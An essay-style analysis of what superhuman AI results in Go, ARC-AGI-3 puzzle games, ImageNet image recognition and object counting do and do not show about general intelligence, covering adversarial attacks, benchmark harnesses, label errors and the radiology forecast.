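| AlphaZero | Rules and a way to represent the board | Which moves to consider, who is winning | New rules and representation, fresh training |

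Loukides and Lorica were right on both points about chess. The approach used for Go carried over, but a network trained on Go still couldn't play chess. The approach produced specialists, and it needed exact rules, an undisputed winner and a computer that could play millions of games cheaply, conditions that few jobs meet even one of.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist, about whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they call "foom". Hanson expected powerful AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many special-purpose parts from many companies. Yudkowsky expected it to depend mostly on a few simple, general ideas.

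In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. DeepMind, a single laboratory, had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and built a stronger program with a simpler design. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so much better that the contest was no longer interesting. He granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each subject even for a system with whatever makes humans general, a system without it shouldn't have been able to do this.

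Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that far outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical trends. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or close to it. Most real software solves problems through complicated combinations of simple tools, so programmers spend their effort managing the complexity. He thought the best evidence would come from the strongest broad systems, whereas AlphaGo Zero was a narrow one.

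Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed on the facts about Go but disagreed about what else resembles it. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise alone, and answered that people had the same closed world and still took centuries to develop their skill. That is a good answer about how fast a machine can learn from perfect feedback, but it doesn't show that other subjects can supply such feedback, and Hanson's case is stronger on that point. But Hanson seems to have given the result too little weight. Earlier chess and Go programs contained a lot of knowledge about the game, and a general method had now replaced nearly all of it, which made a similar change at least a little more likely in other subjects.

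In the discussion that followed, a commenter who leaned towards Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw a long run of AI systems that grew more capable without growing more complex. Language models fit this description fairly well, since one basic design now handles law, programming and mathematics, and that favours Yudkowsky. But the models learned these skills from an enormous quantity of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson said would matter and that AlphaGo Zero did without.

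### How amateurs beat a superhuman program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that machines had not mastered Go, although by 2017 they seemed to have done so. They targeted KataGo, a free program that uses AlphaZero's methods and plays far better than any human professional.

Researchers froze the Go program KataGo so it could no longer learn, then trained a second program solely to beat it. In self-play, both sides improve together, but this attacker faced only frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

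The first successful attacker won by tricking KataGo into ending the game early, under a scoring rule that counts stray stones human players would agree were dead. Amateurs could easily beat this attacker, and Go players objected that it had exploited the rules. The researchers then produced an attacker that didn't need this trick and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

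The later attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. Then it gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all of it. A person can copy this because the plan is easy to describe and needs no deep calculation, and because KataGo doesn't respond to the danger while the ring is being surrounded. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, had won 14 of 15 games this way without a computer's help during play.

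The blind spot probably exists because KataGo learned by playing itself, and such rings seldom arise in those games, so it had little chance to learn how to respond to them. A human professional might lose to an unfamiliar trap once or twice, but would be unlikely to lose to it nearly every time. KataGo doesn't learn between games unless somebody retrains it.

KataGo is still superhuman on average. Suppose it beats ordinary opponents 99.9% of the time and players who know the trick 3% of the time. If one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, its overall win rate is still about 99.8%. From that record, an observer could learn how the program does against typical opponents, but almost nothing about how it does against someone looking for its weaknesses. The results also don't fit on a single scale of skill at Go, because KataGo beats professionals but some amateurs can beat KataGo, and the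 professionals would beat most of those amateurs.

Retraining gave KataGo only limited protection. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the ring trap to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. After a version of KataGo went through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, a new attacker still won 81%. Against a program that used a different type of neural network, an attacker won 78%. The defended programs could often resist attacks they had met before, but most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo had apparently learned to avoid particular traps without learning what they had in common, so its training did not generalise even within Go.

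### Games that nobody has practised

AlphaZero trained separately for each game it played. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of generality because the player meets each game for the first time during the test. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, its progress through the levels and a list of available inputs, such as directions, clicks or undo. It doesn't know what the objects are, what the inputs do to them or what completes a level, and has to find out by trying things.

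The score depends on both success and the number of actions. If people need $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, its credit is roughly $(h/a)^2$. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that never finishes gets nothing. Later levels count for more. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, $h$ was originally the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players, with no extra credit for beating it. The rules are now more lenient. ARC Prize now takes $h$ from the median player who finished the level, and *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness on the games, reports a maximum credit of 115% per level.

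Progress in 2026 was very fast. The Decoder reported that the best score at the March launch was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Minimal |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Minimal |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Minimal |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Minimal (now "Standard") |
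| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto was amazed that a model capable of research mathematics scored only 7.8% on games where he believed people reliably score over 90%. He was also amazed that this was almost 20 times the score of its predecessor from three months earlier, and he remarked that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be over within the year. He turned out to be right about the trend.

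His figure for people is doubtful, though. People can solve all of the games in the sense that somebody has solved each one, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's published game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low figure, but anyone can check it against the same records. If it is about right, a model that scores 38% is much closer to an ordinary person than the claim that humans solve every game would suggest.

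The jump to 30% in July could have come from better reasoning or better preparation. ARC Prize credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with stronger logic that helped it explore and plan in unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less on its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. The pattern doesn't prove that Anthropic trained the model on such games, but a sceptic would expect it from practice, and a general gain in reasoning doesn't easily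 explain it.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

In March, ARC Prize chose a minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of the people who built the software around it. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using a harness that people had designed by hand for that game, but scored zero on an unfamiliar game with the same harness. The high score depended on what the harness's designers knew about the first game, much as Deep Blue's play depended on what its designers knew about chess.

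OpenAI complained in July that the minimal harness had a different fault. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material before it ran out of room. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces).

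Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. This distinction seems right, because a setting that helps with any long task gives the model no information about these games, while a hand-made harness may contain much of the solution.

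ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. Its Standard harness leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward, while the Provider Adapter lets the model use the memory features its maker designed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

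The Standard figure is better for comparing models made by different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. TNW's title goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model, because the adapter contains no rules for the games and earlier models that kept their reasoning did much worse.

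ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the adapter and at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had worked out how a game behaved, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept track of the games in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it played. The count covers only actions inside the game and leaves out everything Astra learned in training, so it can't show whether the model learns efficiently in the wider sense.

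### "Saturated" and "general"

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and ARC Prize wrote of the same result that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The statements are compatible because OpenAI's is about the test, which has almost no room left for improvement under adapter conditions. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its criteria after the result. But it also wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra still fell well short.

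OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than the company's statement about the test. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he says he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The game results give his view some support because they rule out the old complaint that a machine can play only what its makers trained it to play, at least for small puzzles with fixed rules and a definite end. They are weak evidence of how a system would handle a task that has a vague goal, lasts for months, or involves other people trying to make the system fail, as KataGo's opponents did.

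Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers scores up to 20 November 2026, lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Google model had reached 97.46% by 13 October, less than six weeks after Astra's launch. This is weak evidence against the part of Yudkowsky's case in which one laboratory pulls far ahead of the rest.

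On the same list, two models with similar scores on still puzzles have very different scores on games, so results on one kind of puzzle can be a poor guide to results on another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and on ARC-AGI-2 they score 83.9% and 81.7%. In those older benchmarks, the solver studies a few examples and fills in a grid. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%. The models may have used different harnesses, which the list doesn't record, and that could account for part of the gap.

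## What did superhuman image recognition show?

Labelling photographs, unlike playing a board game, has no exact rules or definite winner, so a machine that does it better than people might seem to have a more widely useful skill. The best-known result of this kind came from the ImageNet contest, which its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs, every one labelled with one of 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to letter openers. The organisers then tested the programs on 100,000 photographs whose labels they kept secret.

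A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which no guess matched the label. Programs were allowed several guesses because a photograph might show a desk, a laptop and a mug but carry only the label "desk". The extra guesses also removed the need to tell some similar categories apart. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognised a turtle could name all five and be sure of including the right one. Researchers also use top-1 accuracy, which allows only one guess.

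| Year | Winning top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto produced the sharp fall in 2012 with a deep neural network that had 60 million adjustable settings. The runner-up used older methods and had an error of 26.2%. A year later nearly every team used deep networks. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017 because it had served its purpose.

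In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94%, just below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had given for a human. The team's paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, called this the first published case of a machine beating people on the contest. It also warned that the result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

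### Who was the human?

The 5.1% human error rate came from one person, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page for the task that showed each photograph beside the list of categories, with 13 example pictures per category. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong. If the organisers had used the second annotator's error rate as the human benchmark, machines would have reached human level in 2013.

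Microsoft's lead of 0.16 percentage points could also be due to chance. With 1,500 photographs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points either way, so the first annotator's true error rate could easily have been anything from 4.0% to 6.2%.

The person and the machine also failed on different photographs. About 37% of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar animals, in a contest with more than 120 kinds of dog, and another 24% came from not realising that a category was on the list. Much of what the machine did better was identifying dog breeds. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had more trouble with small or thin objects and with colour-filtered photographs.

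Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of them trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a judge of dog shows. The test allowed one guess per photograph but accepted any correct label. The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%. Models from early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began, scored 3 to 9 percentage points below the five people.

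By this measure the 2015 claim was premature, since the best models matched well-trained people only about five years later. An optimist could fairly reply that hardly anyone trains for two months to label photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely hard for untrained people, so the models had probably outperformed most people well before 2015.

### The same test with new photographs

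A high score on one set of photographs might not carry over to another. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set as much like the original as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time. They hired workers on the same online marketplace, gave them nearly the same instructions and kept 10,000 correctly labelled images. They ran existing models on these images without retraining.

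Every model's top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Its drop in top-5 accuracy equalled about five years of progress in the contest.

Researchers had been checking their models against the same photographs for almost a decade, so the obvious explanation was that they had gradually fitted the models to those photographs. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had the most tuning behind them. They lost slightly less than the older ones. The models stayed in almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line,

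$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

A model that scored 70% on the original photographs would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. A ten-point improvement on the old test therefore corresponds to an improvement of about eleven points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder, and they offered a simple model of how this could produce both results. Suppose each program $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. If the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty in a suitable way, the program's accuracy is

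$$\alpha_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a share of the bell curve. Take two programs with skills 1 and 1.5, and let $\sigma$ be 1. When the average difficulty is 0 they score 76% and 86%. If it rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 76%. Both scores fall, the order stays the same, and the gap between the programs widens from 10 points to 12.

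Sceptics can cite the drop in accuracy on the new photographs, while optimists can point out that the models' ranking survived. Both are right, but the two results support different conclusions. The surviving ranking shows that years of work on ImageNet had improved a real skill, because no program could have memorised photographs that nobody had collected yet. The drop shows that the 83% score depended on the photographs as well as the model. For a forecaster, benchmark scores are therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for measuring how close any of them is to human performance.

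The scores depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues chose the photographs. They showed each candidate image to at least ten workers and recorded how many thought it belonged to the category. They then built three test sets from the same pool.

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
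| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet results varied by 14 points between them, about as much as they varied between the deep networks tested, excluding the very earliest designs.

Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching was flawed. With only about ten workers per image, a doubtful picture can get a good score by luck. The Flickr pool contained many doubtful pictures, so those that seemed to match the originals were on average less clear than the originals. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this left less than 4 points of the drop unexplained.

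This helps the optimists only if a fair test should have excluded the harder pictures. Shankar and colleagues had their five people label both the old and new sets, and each person's two scores were within a point of each other. The models they tested scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new set, even when any correct label counted. All five people beat the best model on the new set. Whatever made the new pictures harder for machines barely affected people, as a sceptic would predict if people and machines recognise objects differently.

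### Chairs lying on their sides

Recht and colleagues tried to change nothing, but for ObjectNet, a dataset released in 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately varied things that photographers usually keep constant. People tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. For ObjectNet, paid workers photographed objects in their own homes, with instructions on which way to turn the object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. The dataset contains 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, including hammers on beds and chairs on their sides. On the 113 kinds that also appear in ImageNet, leading models' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

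Some of that loss had little to do with odd poses. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, cropped the photographs so the models saw mainly the object, and recovered about 10 to 15 points. Wrong labels explain some of the rest, but probably not much. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimate that at least 436 of 18,574 ObjectNet images, or about 2%, are mislabelled. The remaining drop is far larger than the one Recht and colleagues found.

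Adding an unexpected object to a picture can make a program mislabel or miss the other objects in it. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes a 2018 experiment in which Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room. A program that had correctly identified the chair, the books and the person then called the chair a couch and missed objects it had found before, sometimes ones far from the elephant. Gary Marcus took the result as a reminder that "'deep learning' isn't really that deep".

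Geirhos and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the test items but fails when conditions change. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did perfectly on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes moved to different corners, it classified stars as moons because it had learned only where the shapes were.

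Photographs are full of such regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can identify cows partly by recognising grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. An ordinary test won't reveal the problem if its photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, because the shortcut works on both. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommended testing systems on data where the suspected shortcut doesn't work.

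Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. A student who memorises past exam answers takes a similar shortcut. Shortcuts are therefore weak evidence that machines are uniquely shallow, but these examples support the sceptics' complaint about inferring a broad skill from a score.

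### Is the village fake?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed every pixel in a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see. A network that had identified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence identified the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An image altered to fool a system in this way is called an adversarial example.

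Their recipe is short. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ a measure of how wrong the network is. Then

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The formula changes each number in the image by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever makes the network more wrong. A typical input image contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a network simply multiplied each by a weight of size 0.01 and added up the results. Changing each number by 0.007 in the harmful direction would move the total by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. This is why networks that can handle ordinary noise still fail on noise that somebody has designed.

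Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded that even classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that looks real only from the road, because they work on natural photographs but fail on adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one in ways people could not see, so that a network assigned it to another category picked at random. They then relabelled each photograph with its new category, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, nearly the whole collection looked mislabelled.

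They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless, the network should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing, but it scored about 63%. In a tougher version, all the altered images in a category carried the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still scored about 44%.

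The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks use such patterns because they help classify photographs, and that adversarial examples exploit them. But this doesn't explain every adversarial example. In a 2019 reply in the journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs.

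The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues seems to me strong evidence against the idea that the networks' high scores have nothing real behind them. But it doesn't support the claim that the machines see as we do. If a network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, human intuition is a bad guide to which changes will make it fail, and a score equal to a person's is weak evidence that it will do well where the person would. KataGo's defeat by a trap that amateurs can use was a similar surprise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" describes these systems better than "fake" or "human-level" does.

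### Did the success tell us about the machines or about the task?

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, instead argued in Communications of the ACM in 2018 that the successes revealed more about the problems than about neural networks. Most AI researchers had expected that recognising a dog in a hat would require a program to represent knowledge about dogs and hats and reason with it. A neural network does neither. It is a very flexible mathematical function from pixels to labels, which engineers adjust until it fits many examples.

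Researchers had known for decades that such functions could in principle capture any relation between inputs and outputs. In Darwiche's view, they then discovered that for some tasks, including object recognition, the function is small enough to store and easy enough to find with the data and computers now available. By this reasoning, the ImageNet results lowered our estimate of how much intelligence it takes to label photographs, much as Deep Blue did for chess.

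He added that seeing as well as humans do isn't a sign of human-level intelligence, because eagles see superbly and can't build a telescope. He also thought the field had quietly lowered its standards. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of perfect accuracy, but someone who can't read French is glad of a program that gets anything right. Similarly, a photo search is still a good product if it sometimes returns a dog instead of a cat.

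Darwiche illustrated the limits of fitting functions with a machine in which air inflates a balloon and the balloon lifts a lever. With enough measurements, one can learn a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. The function can't predict what would happen if somebody pinched the balloon, because it doesn't represent the balloon. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict this without having seen it happen.

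Darwiche's argument is convincing about what ImageNet showed by 2018. It is a weaker guide to the future because it depends on which other tasks have functions that engineers can find, and he said openly that nobody knew. Engineers have since found functions for many more tasks. Darwiche wondered whether a single learned function could play Go competitively without search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind reported a learned function that played chess at grandmaster level in online games without search, although it had learned from positions that a searching program had evaluated.

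Other sceptical arguments from the period became outdated sooner. *Artificial intelligence still isn't a game changer*, a 2017 Bloomberg column in Business Standard, called the image classifiers one-trick ponies. It quoted the AI Index, an annual report, which observed that a person who reads Chinese can probably also understand the spoken language and recommend a Chinese restaurant, while AI would need a different system for each task. That was true at the time, but a single general-purpose model now does all three.

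### The radiologists

Hinton based a forecast about radiology directly on image recognition. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed, and hospitals are short of radiologists. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025), reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. Vacancies were at record levels, and average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016 and used more than 250 AI models. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he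 had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

There is some support for his claim about image analysis. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast-screening X-ray. In the MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, an AI system sorted the X-rays by risk so that most needed only one reader. Early results, published in 2023, showed that this cut readings by 44% without missing more cancers at screening. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group with the usual two readers.

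Other systems have done worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network for detecting pneumonia could tell which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that staff place on the patient. Some hospitals have many more pneumonia cases than others, so the marker worked as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

But the forecast would have failed even with perfect software, because it treated a job as a single task. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the time spent on interpretation, it would save 18% of working hours. If the number of scans then grew by 4% a year, a hospital would need as many radiologists as before within five years. Cheaper and faster readings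 may also lead doctors to order more scans.

This is one heavily regulated profession, so it can't show that jobs in general are safe from AI. It does show that someone can correctly judge that machines will soon be good at a task and still be wrong about what will happen to the people who do it. A sceptic who predicted in 2016 that employment would hold up because the software would never be good enough would have been right about employment, but for a bad reason.

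### Image classification in 2026

Training image models on a wider range of pictures has fixed some of their old weaknesses. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. It matched an older network's 76.2% on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. On ObjectNet, which includes furniture in odd positions, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%, so two systems with the same ImageNet score differed by about 40 points.

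Scores on ImageNet have little room left to rise, partly because its labels are unreliable. Volkov and colleagues went through all 50,000 photographs in the set researchers usually test on. They judged about 12% of the labels to be wrong and found that a third of the photographs show objects from more than one category. The best classifier in their comparison, EVA-02, scores 91.3% on the old labels, excluding photographs that show none of the 1,000 categories. Their figures imply that EVA-02 gives the same wrong label for about a third of the mislabelled photographs, so it has apparently learned the labellers' habits as well as the objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* had already reported that the gains of then-recent models looked substantially smaller against a new set of labels.

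General-purpose models are worse at this test than the specialists. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, scores 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the corrected ones. A version of the network that won the contest in 2015 gets 78.3% on the old labels. Yet general models depend less on the setting. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each object and showed it almost without background, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Google's Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7% and ended up slightly ahead. (Many of the cut-out objects were tiny, which accounts for some of both drops.)

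Bad labels also distort the lists of failures that sceptics cite. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, and a model correctly identifies 95% of all the photographs. It makes about 48 real mistakes on the 950 with correct labels, but it is also marked wrong on nearly all of the other 50, usually because its answer is right and the label is not. If someone collects these failures into a "hard" test, about half of the photographs in it will have wrong labels. Something similar happened with ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that earlier models got wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the set has wrong labels.

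## What does a miscounted object show?

A system that labels photographs better than people do may still count five triangles in a drawing that contains seven. Many sceptics find this more revealing than a mislabelled dog, because anyone who can count seven things can also count eight. Their argument has four steps:

1. Counting follows a simple rule, which is to add one for each object.
2. A system that had the rule would not fail when the numbers got larger.
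3. AI systems do fail when the numbers get larger.
4. So they don't have the rule, and their right answers come from matching patterns in their training data.

The rule really is simple, but applying it to a picture takes more than adding one. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, write the task as

$$f(\mathcal{I},q)=\big|\{o\in g(\mathcal{I}) : \mathrm{match}(o,q)\}\big| .$$

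Here $g(\mathcal{I})$ is the collection of objects in the picture $\mathcal{I}$, $q$ is the question, and the bars mean "the number of". A system has to pick out the objects, decide which fit the question, and work out how many there are. It can miss a half-hidden apple, or mistake a plastic apple for a real one, even if it has no trouble with numbers.

Psychologists also divide counting into parts. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems against principles that Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out in 1978 for children's counting. Each object gets exactly one number word, the words always come in the same order, and the last word gives the total. The procedure works for any kind of thing, and it doesn't matter which object the child starts with. A child can follow some of these principles before others, so having the rule is a matter of degree.

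### Twenty plain shapes

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced VLMCountBench, a test designed to remove every difficulty except counting. Its pictures show triangles, squares and circles outlined in black on white, all the same size and never overlapping. Each picture contains one, two or three types of shape, with 1 to 20 of each. Eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered 200 questions for each number of shape types. Guo and colleagues asked for a short answer and did not request step-by-step reasoning, although two of the models reasoned anyway.

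They scored the answers in two ways. Exact accuracy is the share of counts that were correct. Relative error is the size of the miss divided by the true number, so an answer of 9 for 10 circles has a relative error of 10%. The table gives the results for four of the eight models, with relative error in brackets.

| Model | One type of shape | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% (4%) | 56% (5%) | 45% (7%) |
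| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% (4%) | 54% (5%) | 30% (13%) |
| GPT-4o | 44% (7%) | 39% (10%) | 23% (17%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% (14%) | 21% (23%) | 22% (25%) |

Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "can count reliably when only one shape type is present". That is hard to reconcile with the exact scores, since even the best model got 40% of these easy counts wrong. The claim fits the relative errors better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 42% of the one-shape pictures, but its average error across all of them was only 4%, so a typical wrong answer was off by about 10%. It might have answered 11 for 10 circles, or 18 for 20. The same answers let a sceptic cite 58% accuracy and an optimist cite a 4% average error.

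The scores fall as the number of shape types rises, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with mixtures. But the number of objects rises too, from about 10 on average in a one-shape picture to more than 30 in a three-shape picture, and this may matter more than the mixture. A breakdown by number of objects would help to settle the question, but they don't give one. According to *SITUATE* (2026), which presents a set of training pictures for counting, Guo and colleagues did not release their dataset either, so nobody else can easily check.

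They also told the models to count the way a careful person might, for example by doing the left half of the picture and then the right half. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46% with this advice, compared with 58% in the column for the original prompt. However, this may be a comparison between hard pictures and easy ones. The "original" scores are identical to those for pictures with one type of shape, while another piece of advice, to count one type at a time, only makes sense for mixtures. The lower score therefore may not show that the model couldn't follow a counting procedure.

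### Can someone who has the rule still miscount?

People who have the rule miscount all the time. Jia and colleagues cite research on children who know the counting routine perfectly well but lose their place in a large or untidy group, and skip objects or count them twice. Suppose someone makes a slip on a share $p$ of the objects, and any slip spoils the total. The chance of an exact answer for $n$ objects is then

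$$P(\text{exact}) = (1-p)^n .$$

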